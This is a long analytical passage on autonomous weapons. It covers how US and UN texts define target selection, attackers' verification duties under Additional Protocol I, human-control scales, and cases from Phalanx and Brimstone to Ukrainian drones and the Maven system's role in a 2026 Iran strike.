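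The definition sets no limit on the size of a group, the area it covers or the time since the operator last saw it. "Specific" must require more than a description, because otherwise "all enemy tanks in the province" would be a group and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous. The word most naturally means that the operator must have picked out the members. But if an eleventh vehicle joins a column of ten, the weapon may be unable to tell it from the others. The operator can confine the attack to the original group only by releasing the weapon when and where its sensor should find nothing else that matches.

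In a 2025 paper for the United Nations, the United States described homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, which operators generally fire when they expect the missile to find the target they mean to hit. Sari points out that if operators loosen those conditions until the missile can acquire any member of a class within a search area, it comes close to being a weapon that selects its own targets. Whether the operator or the missile selects the target can therefore depend on how the operator uses the missile.

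### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Sari's analysis, which he was still revising in late August, uses the 2023 definitions.

In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone, while the choice of target is moving into the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. They want the update to extend the definition to any agent that passes the same test, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

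This would close a gap, because an official who looks only at the missiles could miss the autonomy if a program at headquarters picks the targets and sends coordinates to simple missiles that select nothing themselves. But Bondar and Mande also say that the directive would then reach any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader than their own definition and could cover a program that only labels satellite images for an analyst. Sari excludes such decision-support systems from the weapons category because at least one human decision stands between their output and the use of force.

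In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a lighter revision but acknowledges that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The United Nations draft of June 2026

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons has the same difficulty. Its "rolling text" is a draft that the chair revises between sessions. The version Sari analyses, which has the same date as the American memorandum, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and integrated technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening.

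Under paragraph 1A, which clarifies how lists are treated, a system can still count as autonomous when a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" for it. A draft from March 2026 referred only to "the specific target(s)". The June wording adds "group" without defining it, so the UN text now has the same ambiguity as the American directive.

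The verbs have changed repeatedly too. The text of August 2024 had "identify, select and engage", and the next version had "identify and/or select, and engage". "Identify" disappeared in May 2025 and returned that December. Delegations that wanted "and/or" worried that, if "select" means the final approval of a target, a government could keep a system outside the definition by adding an official who approves whatever the machine proposes. Opposing delegations feared that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully.

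Sari would drop "identify" again and read "select" broadly, to cover both finding out what something is and choosing to attack it. On that reading, no weapon today carries out every stage of selection, because people define the category and build the target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which the weapon will apply force. A useful definition must therefore account for how people and the weapon share the stages.

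### What an attacker has to verify

How they share the stages matters legally because of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must do everything feasible to check that its objectives are military and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. Sari divides this duty into four elements:

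- gathering information about the prospective target;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective;
- individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the other three steps relate.

In NATO's planned targeting cycle, target development supplies most of the information about a target, and quality control checks it. Validation determines whether the target is lawful, and positive identification finishes singling out the specific person or object to be attacked.

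The duty applies to the particular object under attack. A staff officer can establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that does not establish that a particular shape on a sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. International courts have taken the same approach. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone in which they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty, because attackers must keep reassessing the target until they strike.

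The category an operator specifies does not by itself determine what share of a weapon's matches will be wrong, because that also depends on what else is in the zone. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 5% of lorries for launchers. In a zone with ten of each, it will on average match 9.5 launchers and half a lorry, so 5% of its matches will be wrong. If eighty more lorries drive in, the same weapon with the same description will match 4.5 lorries on average, and 32% of its matches will be wrong.

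Sari therefore concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty when activating an autonomous weapon. The operator can characterise the category of target then, but there is no particular object to single out yet, so the duty continues until the weapon has found one.

The proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No one can estimate either for an unknown target in an unknown place, so this assessment also has to wait until after launch. Sari sees three ways to handle it. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which he thinks is beyond current AI. Or its makers can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful and may not protect civilian buildings.

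### Two ways to divide the work

Sari applies the four elements to two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. In the first, based on the Harpy, an operator sends a munition to search an area for enemy air-defence radars, which it recognises by their emissions. The operator completes the legal characterisation before launch by defining the category and deciding how certain a match must be. The weapon does some of the information gathering, checks how well the signal fits and individuates the target. It carries out only a modest part of the duty, because the signal it detects is the feature that puts the radar in the category. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, which leaves little time to lose the target.

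The second configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise targets from images. Normally, the aircrew assign a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks the ones it finds and divides its attack among them. Humans still define the two categories and set the ranking criteria, but the weapon now compares targets with each other as well as matching them to a category.

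The weapon also does a larger share of the verification. It relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. It must keep track of a chosen vehicle while approaching it. If it continues to learn and adjusts its own target profile, it begins to change the category that the operator characterised.

These configurations show that two weapons with equally short instructions can be given very different shares of the duty. They reveal less about the stakes, because the first weapon may identify a radar almost perfectly and still be unable to detect that the radar stands beside a school.

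### Must a person make every legal judgement?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, takes a stricter view in a 2026 paper that Sari discusses. It accepts that machines may do technical tasks but holds that determinations of lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes", because they depend on context and values that a generalised target profile cannot capture. An autonomous weapon gets no human input after activation, so its user must make those determinations beforehand for every strike that could occur in the area while the weapon is active.

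In effect, whoever writes a category list has to vouch for anything the weapon might select from it. This standard is demanding, which is why the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and situations in which armed forces use these weapons.

Sari objects that the technical and legal parts are not so easy to separate, because a weapon that compares a signal with its library is already carrying out part of verification. He also thinks the ICRC's premise implies a broader ban than the ICRC recommends. If only a person may make the legal determinations, and one of them concerns an object that nobody has yet found, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC recommends banning only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that attack people directly.

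The ICRC could answer that Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, but does not require certainty. An operator who has watched an empty stretch of sea for an hour and then sends a weapon to search it for ten minutes may know nearly as much about each possible target as a pilot would. The tighter the limits on area and time, the closer a category list comes to a named one and the less the two positions differ in practice. They differ completely when a weapon searches a city for six hours.

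Sari's own position limits commanders' discretion. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must take part, other things being equal. But if involving them would slow the attack so much that it lost its military value, he would allow the machine to perform all four elements, provided it is good enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

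### A duty to exercise discretion

In a 2016 chapter that Sari cites, the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC avoids. They reason that the law of armed conflict obliges attackers to exercise discretion and that automated systems cannot do so.

"Discretion" here means judgement about the case at hand, which is close to the first of Dworkin's weak senses. A weapon can be able to reach many different outcomes and still lack this kind of judgement. That might matter because the British military manual places the duty to take precautions on anyone, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier, who "has any discretion in the way the attack is carried out". When an operator leaves the choice of vehicle to a weapon, no person exercises that part of the discretion, and a weapon cannot owe a legal duty.

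Sari replies that the duty stays with the people who plan or decide upon the attack, and that Article 57 does not dictate which instruments they may use to fulfil it. The legal scholar Diego Mauri adds that the argument from the need for contextual judgement "proves too much", because it is an objection to the limits of current technology, which better machine learning might overcome. Attackers must also presume civilian status in case of doubt. Sari argues that a weapon applies this presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, whether or not it can be said to doubt anything.

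This last reply works better for some kinds of doubt than for others. A confidence score covers only the features in the target profile. If the enemy has abandoned a launcher and refugees are sheltering under it, the score may still be 99%. A soldier who could see the refugees would have a reason to stop, but the weapon would stop only if its designers had thought of such a case.

Other critics would object even if the machines made fewer errors. Article 36, a British organisation named after the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, has called since 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Its director, Richard Moyes, argued in 2016 that a person must apply legal judgement to the attack on each specific military objective at the time of the attack, and that programming a machine to do so abandons human agency under the law. The organisation has also proposed a ban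 on target profiles that represent people. But Moyes's argument needs a reason why human judgement about a small, well-understood area does not count if it was exercised an hour earlier.

### Choosing among lawful targets

Verification determines which targets may be on the list, and Article 57(3) governs the choice among them. An attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar military advantage must select the one expected to endanger civilian lives and civilian objects least.

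Suppose that destroying any one of three railway bridges would stop the same supply trains for a week. Planners expect an attack to kill eight civilians at the bridge in the town, two at the bridge near a village, and none at the bridge in open country. All three bridges could pass validation, and an attack on any of them might satisfy the proportionality rule if considered alone. But the choice among them can still make a difference of eight expected civilian deaths, and only attacking the bridge in open country complies with Article 57(3). A lawful list can therefore leave the morally decisive choice to the selector.

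The rule applies only where the advantages are similar, so a planner who rates the town bridge more highly can avoid the rule. It also has no effect if the order is to destroy all three.

Human planners can compare the bridges side by side, which Roorda places at the validation stage, when staff have information on each target. A weapon with a category list may encounter its candidates one at a time. Sari thinks Article 57(3) may apply when a weapon is programmed to choose between several targets rather than attack the first that qualifies. In that case, its operators cannot finish complying with the rule before launch.

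Those two designs could differ greatly in how many civilians they kill. Suppose a zone contains five launchers of equal military value, and the expected number of civilian deaths from striking each is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten. A weapon that attacks the first launcher it finds will kill an average of five civilians. One that finds all five, estimates the danger correctly and attacks the safest will kill an average of 1.7. It would be perverse if designers could escape the duty by building the cruder weapon, and another part of Article 57, which requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods, counts against doing so.

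### Where a human list and a machine choice fall on Sharkey's scale

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a scale of human control over weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use a slightly modified version:

1. A human selects the targets and initiates any attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
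4. A program selects and engages targets, and a human supervisor can abort the attack.
5. A program selects targets and attacks on the basis of goals set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

When people write the list and a machine chooses from it, the system can be at level 3, 4 or 5, depending on what people do after the machine has chosen. The level does not depend on how long the list was or whether anyone had looked at the items on it. At level 2, the machine writes the list and a human chooses from it. This ranks as the second-highest level of human control, although a program that offers three targets out of a thousand has already excluded the other 997.

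Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default and allow exceptions only by international agreement. Level 3 may be acceptable for planned targets, because people have already made the targeting decisions. Level 4 may be acceptable for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets. They regard level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control. They reject what they call the Dutch approach, the view that commanders exercise enough control at the planning stage, because it offers little help with targets that turn up later. Roorda comes close to that view, arguing that the law doesn't require a weapon itself to distinguish soldiers from civilians, as long as people decide responsibly when and how to use it.

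The scale and the legal definitions can classify the same weapon in opposite ways. Suppose a commander validates twelve buildings and lets a weapon pick which one to strike. Because people determined the group, the weapon is not autonomous under the June 2026 text and is semi-autonomous under the American directive. But if nobody reviews its pick, it operates at level 5 on the scale. If one of the buildings stands next to a clinic and the others offer a similar advantage, moving the weapon to level 3 would let a person apply Article 57(3) before it fires.

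## Weapons that choose a target within an approved category

Armed forces have used weapons that select their own targets for decades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. Weapons that search for targets on land or at sea are much rarer. All these weapons work from a list of target categories, but the breadth of the categories varies, as do the area and time that people allow for the search.

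### From a category to one object

Such a weapon gets from a category to one object in five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The weapon searches a fixed area for a fixed time | The commander or operator, before launch |
| Sensing | A radar, camera, heat sensor or microphone detects objects | Designers choose the sensor, but weather, terrain and the enemy affect what it detects |
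| Comparison | Software compares each object with the target profile | Engineers and intelligence staff build the profile, and an operator may choose which one to load |
| Threshold | An object counts as a match if its score is high enough | Usually the designers, sometimes the operator |
| Choice | If several objects match, a rule picks one | Designers or operators write the rule, and the weapon applies it |

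Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the comparison in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) as pattern matching against a library of approved targets. He says the weapon does not attack anything missing from the library. Each entry records what a sensor can measure, such as the sound of a submarine or the outline of a ship. According to SIPRI, operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models. The missile compares these with what its infrared sensor detects to identify a ship's class.

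Matches are rarely perfect, because a tank may be muddy or half hidden behind a wall. With a lower match threshold, the weapon detects more real targets but also accepts more false ones. No threshold can prevent both missed targets and false matches unless targets and other objects never look alike to the sensor.

The rules a weapon uses to select among several matches are often classified. If it attacks the first match it finds, it picks a target without comparing the matches, and its flight path determines which vehicle it hits.

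People would also lose control of the profile if a weapon could revise it in flight. By March 2016, when the ICRC held an expert meeting, researchers were working on software that would learn new targets in real time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports one participant's argument that a weapon changing its own functioning would in principle become a new weapon and need a new legal review.

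### Phalanx and Harpy

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. According to SIPRI, the gun's control system checks whether each object is getting closer, whether its path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. Guns of this type generally engage the most imminent threat first.

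This category leaves the gun little discretion, because very few harmless objects fly towards a warship as fast as a missile. If three missiles approach, the gun can shoot at them in six different orders, which is 2.58 bits of discretion, but the best order is usually obvious. Guns like Phalanx seldom carry equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, so the tests of speed and path must exclude nearly everything that the gun should not shoot. Phalanx can also fire at fast boats, whereas Centurion, a land-based gun of the same type, engages only airborne projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

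The US Navy describes Phalanx as "autonomously performing its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". Saxon (2016) quotes this description in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* as evidence that, on some readings, autonomous weapons have existed for decades.

Harpy, the radar-hunting munition that is the basis for one of Sari's two configurations, is also limited to a narrow category of targets, but operators leave more of the choice to it. They can program it to move on to secondary targets if it cannot find the kind they most want. The newer Harpy NG can search for nine hours. In that time, the crew of a mobile radar could drive the radar into a town, or take it out of the category by switching it off.

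Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, has given conflicting accounts of how the weapon is controlled. Its publicity states that "Harpy operates autonomously", but in June 2015 the company wrote to Saxon that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes". Saxon concludes that the last human decision is the one to launch. SIPRI likewise reports that the original Harpy operates in complete autonomy, but that two successors, the Harpy NG and the Harop, also have a supervised mode in which an operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Armed forces seem to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and to prefer the supervised mode for targets such as armoured vehicles. Azerbaijan reportedly used the supervised mode in April 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

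### Brimstone and LRASM

Brimstone is a British missile weighing about 50 kg, which aircraft fire mostly at vehicles. *Brimstone* (2023), a data sheet from its maker, MBDA, lists three modes. Two let a person point at the target with a laser. The third is "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) says crews can program the missile to search a bounded "kill box" for vehicles beyond their line of sight. According to SIPRI, the missile attacks only armoured vehicles, and its radar can reportedly distinguish them from cars, buses and buildings. The operator has to judge before launch whether civilians or friendly troops are in the box.

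The Royal Air Force first fired a large salvo in combat in September 2011, near Sebha in Libya. NATO had located a concentration of armoured vehicles, and Tornado jets launched about two dozen missiles at it. People had picked the group, and the missiles used radar to head for separate targets within it. The UK government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* reported seven or eight vehicles on fire, with more probably destroyed.

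In a sea trial in May 2013, testers launched three Brimstone missiles in under a second at a mock formation of five attack boats, according to Al Defaiya's *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013). There are ten ways to choose three boats from five, so the missiles had 3.32 bits of discretion. The stakes within the list were zero if all five boats were equally dangerous and none carried civilians.

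A briefing at the Precision Strike Association (2006) annual review listed the sensor's "Autonomous / Fire and forget capability", and the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* says the missile can identify a target autonomously on a busy battlefield. MBDA's data sheet does not use the word "autonomous".

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is an American weapon that can search for a ship with its own sensors. In its first test, on 27 August 2013, a B-1 bomber released a prototype off California. According to DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that helped develop it, the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving, unmanned 260-foot ship and hit it with an inert warhead (*Anti-ship missile prototype successfully conducts first solo test flight*, 2013).

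DARPA's account mentions only one ship. Press reports in 2014 said the missile chose one of three, a story that goes back at least to StrategyPage's *A True Autonomous Hunter-Killer Missile* (2013), which reported three unmanned ships in the test area. Even in that account, the missile searched until it found one of them, so it may have attacked the first ship it detected without comparing it with the others. In a second test in 2013, the missile received targeting updates in flight before identifying the target with its own sensors, according to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2013). BAE Systems (2013), which built the sensor, said it was meant to allow targeted attacks within a group of enemy ships. If operators used the sensor to specify which ship in the group to hit, it could reduce the missile's discretion.

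Lockheed Martin called LRASM "autonomous", as did DARPA in 2013. DARPA's later programme page, *LRASM*, calls it "semi-autonomous". Either label can be right under the American definitions, depending on whether an operator has selected the ship or group beforehand.

| Weapon | Category | What people set | What the category leaves open | How makers or owners describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Fast objects on course to hit the ship | Range of speeds, when to switch it on | The order of firing | Autonomous (US Navy) |
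| Harpy | Emitting radars in an area | Area, route, priorities | Which radar, where, and at what moment | Autonomous in publicity, "man-in-the-loop" in a letter |
| Brimstone, fire-and-forget mode | Armoured vehicles in a box | Box, altitude, number of missiles | Which vehicles | Fire-and-forget |
| LRASM | Enemy warships | Route, target data | Which ship, if several match | Autonomous, later semi-autonomous |

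Even a semi-autonomous weapon can make many selections. Work describes the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. A person chooses a group of armoured vehicles, and the bomb releases 40 small munitions that each select a vehicle from that group.

### Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war

Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine have no discretion over their target, because a person picks it. The operator finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it, and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026) reports that the software can lock on to vehicles or people. According to Trench Art, the software spread to small short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

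The number of drones that search for a class of target is harder to establish. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. A Ukrainian developer told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that both sides already had the ability to field drones that needed no operator but seldom used them. The developer expected wider use within 18 months.

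By mid-2026 there were signs of that change. Ukrainian long-range drones now navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then analyse live video to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). That description could fit either a drone sent to a particular depot or one looking for any launcher. Martyshchenko, reporting for Radio Svoboda, quotes praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away, which the operator may not have seen, and marks it with a square. Here the software proposes the target, even if a person then approves it.

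The clearest report of a drone selecting its own target is *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Katola reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition software. The code was still readable, so they could see what the drone was programmed to look for, which outsiders rarely can. Recognition software alone would not prove that the drone chose the target itself, because a drone that locks on to an operator's choice may carry it too. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that in late October 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

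The published accuracy figures are mostly estimates. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official in 2024 put the hit rate of most units flying small video-steered drones at 30–50%, and that of new pilots as low as 10%. The official mainly blamed jamming and predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80%. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A unit that already hits half its targets cannot improve that much, but a new pilot's rate could rise from 10% to 30 or 40%. The same study puts the average range of target recognition in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, however, reported that the drones could not reliably hit moving targets.

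Even small error rates would matter at the scale Ukraine has planned. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, or about a million, up from 0.5%. A hit rate measures only how often a drone reaches the object it was aiming at. Once drones search for a class of target, how often they aim at the wrong kind of object matters more, and neither side appears to have published that figure.

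### Twenty tanks and 400 civilian vehicles

Suppose an area holds 20 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles. A weapon recognises 90% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. On average it marks 18 tanks and 8 civilian vehicles, so about 31% of the vehicles it marks are civilian, even though it correctly rejects 98% of civilian vehicles.

In general, if there are *T* targets and *C* civilian objects, and the weapon recognises a share *h* of the targets and falsely matches a share *f* of the rest, the share of matches that are wrong is

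*fC* / (*hT* + *fC*).

The operator cannot change *h* or *f* much on the day, but can change *T* and *C* by choosing the place and time. The table uses the same error rates in every row. In the last two rows, the targets are warships and the civilian objects are merchant ships.

| Setting | Targets | Civilian objects | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
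| The original area | 20 | 400 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| The same area at night, with a tenth of the traffic | 20 | 40 | 18 | 0.8 | 4% |
| The same area with no civilians | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| The same area after the tanks have left | 0 | 400 | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| Open sea | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| A busy strait | 5 | 200 | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |

The limits on place and time therefore achieve much of what a named list would. A stricter threshold can get a similar result, but it makes the weapon miss more tanks. Suppose it cut the false-match rate to 0.2% but also cut the recognition rate to 60%. In the original area the weapon would mark 12 tanks and 0.8 civilian vehicles, so 6% of its matches would be wrong. Waiting until night produces just as few false matches, and the weapon marks six more tanks.

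CAPTOR, an American mine of 1979, was designed for an environment with almost no civilians. It was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any that matched a hostile signature. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A participant in the ICRC's meeting thought that the sea in general suited autonomy because it was less cluttered than land. Another replied that this was becoming less true as more scientific and industrial vehicles operated there.

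The time limit matters partly because targets move. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship travelling at 30 knots can move up to 5 nautical miles in ten minutes and 15 in half an hour. The search area after half an hour is therefore nine times as large as after ten minutes and, if merchant ships are evenly spread, contains nine times as many of them.

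The risk to civilians also depends on how the weapon chooses among its matches. In the original area, a weapon that attacks one match at random has a 31% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A weapon that scans the whole area and attacks the highest-scoring match should usually do better, since real tanks tend to score higher. But all eight false matches might be excavators of the same make, which every weapon with that profile would mistake for tanks every time. If those excavators scored higher than muddy tanks, attacking the highest-scoring match would be worse than attacking one at random.

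### The case for such weapons

The strongest argument for autonomy is speed, and it applies mainly to defence. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which shoot at incoming anti-tank missiles. SIPRI cites a report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond, which is too little time for a person to approve a target, can stop one fired from within ten metres.

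Defensive weapons also have a good record. Speakers at the ICRC's meeting said there had been no reports in 11 years of unintended damage from an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over military bases, and no reports of civilian casualties from Trophy, an Israeli active protection system. However, both systems fire at incoming munitions, so their record is weak evidence about weapons that search for vehicles.

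Weapons that select targets can also waste fewer munitions. If 24 missiles each picked one of 24 vehicles at random, they would hit only about 15 different vehicles on average, and the other nine missiles would hit vehicles already targeted. Brimstones in a salvo can coordinate to avoid this. Work makes a broader comparison with the Second World War, when half of American bombs over Germany fell more than 3,300 feet from their targets and the air force sent up to 1,000 bombers at once. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* also contrasts existing autonomous weapons with area bombing. But a guided bomb aimed at a building a person selected is also far better than area bombing, so the comparison supports precise guidance more than machine selection.

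Work also argues that people are bad at identifying targets. An analysis of operations in Afghanistan found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the officers, under stress, believed it was descending to attack.

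That disaster shows that having a person in charge does not guarantee a good decision. It is better evidence for software that helps people identify aircraft than for weapons that attack without human involvement, because the software had the right information and the crew failed to use it.

### The case against, and some replies

Many objections concern predictability. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting asked whether it was acceptable to program a machine to attack a very broad class of targets, and whether a weapon could attack several objectives in a row without returning to base.

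Armed forces can keep the target class and the search narrow, and Work argues that the United States has done so. His main example is LOCAAS, a small American weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let a person check its choices, but it would have added cost, and the enemy could have attacked it.

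LOCAAS shows that an army can turn down a weapon that works, but the United States developed it in peacetime and could wait. In Ukraine, jamming breaks the link between drone and operator, which makes autonomy more attractive and also prevents the operator from vetoing a bad target. An army losing most of its drones to jamming has a much stronger reason to accept false matches than the Pentagon had.

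*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against such weapons, adds that earlier systems were mostly defensive, often stayed in one place alongside their operators and had fixed target profiles. Experience with them may therefore be a poor guide to mobile weapons whose makers keep updating the target profile. CSIS reports that drones in Ukraine need continual new data to keep up with Russian camouflage and decoys, so a measured false-match rate may be out of date within months.

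Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats this kind of fragility as a design problem that operators cannot fix, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled by the time a weapon enters service. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract. That would help with the profile and the threshold, but certifiers cannot know how many buses will be on the road when the weapon is used.

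Saxon objects to the speed of autonomous weapons and thinks designers should slow them down enough for people to reason about the law during an attack. This would defeat the purpose of Phalanx, since the incoming missile would arrive before the system fired. Pausing to consult a person would be much less of a problem for a munition that searches for hours, provided that the communications link works.

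The objections are strongest when the category is people. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can detect a person 3 km away in daylight. Like other guns of its type, it detects people mainly by heat and movement, so it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Its maker, DODAAM, built it to fire on its own, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot, and says all its customers use it.

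Some lawyers reply that the fully autonomous mode could be lawful where civilians are unlikely to be, such as in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. The gun would then avoid shooting civilians only if they stayed out of the zone, because a farmer who strayed into it would match the profile as well as any soldier.

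## The US target list in the 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

Software can also select from a target list without firing anything. The United States used a decision-support system of this kind, the Maven Smart System, when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, at least one American missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab, and more than 150 people died, most of them children. People had put the building on a named list long before the war, and the list still described it as part of a military base. Officials and journalists disagree about how much the software contributed to the strike.

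### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir has been the main contractor since then. Staff use the programme's AI through a platform called the Maven Smart System. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

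The system puts data from many sources on a single map. The data can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

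Computer-vision models then detect objects in satellite and drone footage, and a yellow box appears around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels, but they could never watch all the footage themselves. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its satellite images.

The system also manages target lists. It can suggest targets and help staff set priorities, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Once a user has selected a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The user compares them, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said these steps used to take eight or nine systems. Large language models,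 so far Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents and help analysts find patterns across thousands of detections.

Maven works with two candidate lists, one of targets and one of the forces that could attack them. The choice of weapon also affects civilians, since a heavier bomb damages more nearby buildings. The criteria CSIS mentions from the Pentagon's public demonstrations are time to strike, distance and fuel. A user who ranked weapons by those criteria alone would not consider the civilians nearby, although the system can also display where civilians are.

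### More than 1,000 targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). This averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every three and a half minutes for the rest of the month.

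Maven saves staff as well as time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. But some of the people who used to gather the data might also have noticed mistakes in it. If everyone works a 12-hour shift and the cell has 1,000 targets to process in a day, a cell of 2,000 has 24 hours of staff time for each target, while a cell of 20 has about 14 minutes.

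The staff for the Iran campaign may have been much larger than 20, but Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets are legitimate. He also warned that a design flaw can do outsized damage when software does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations.

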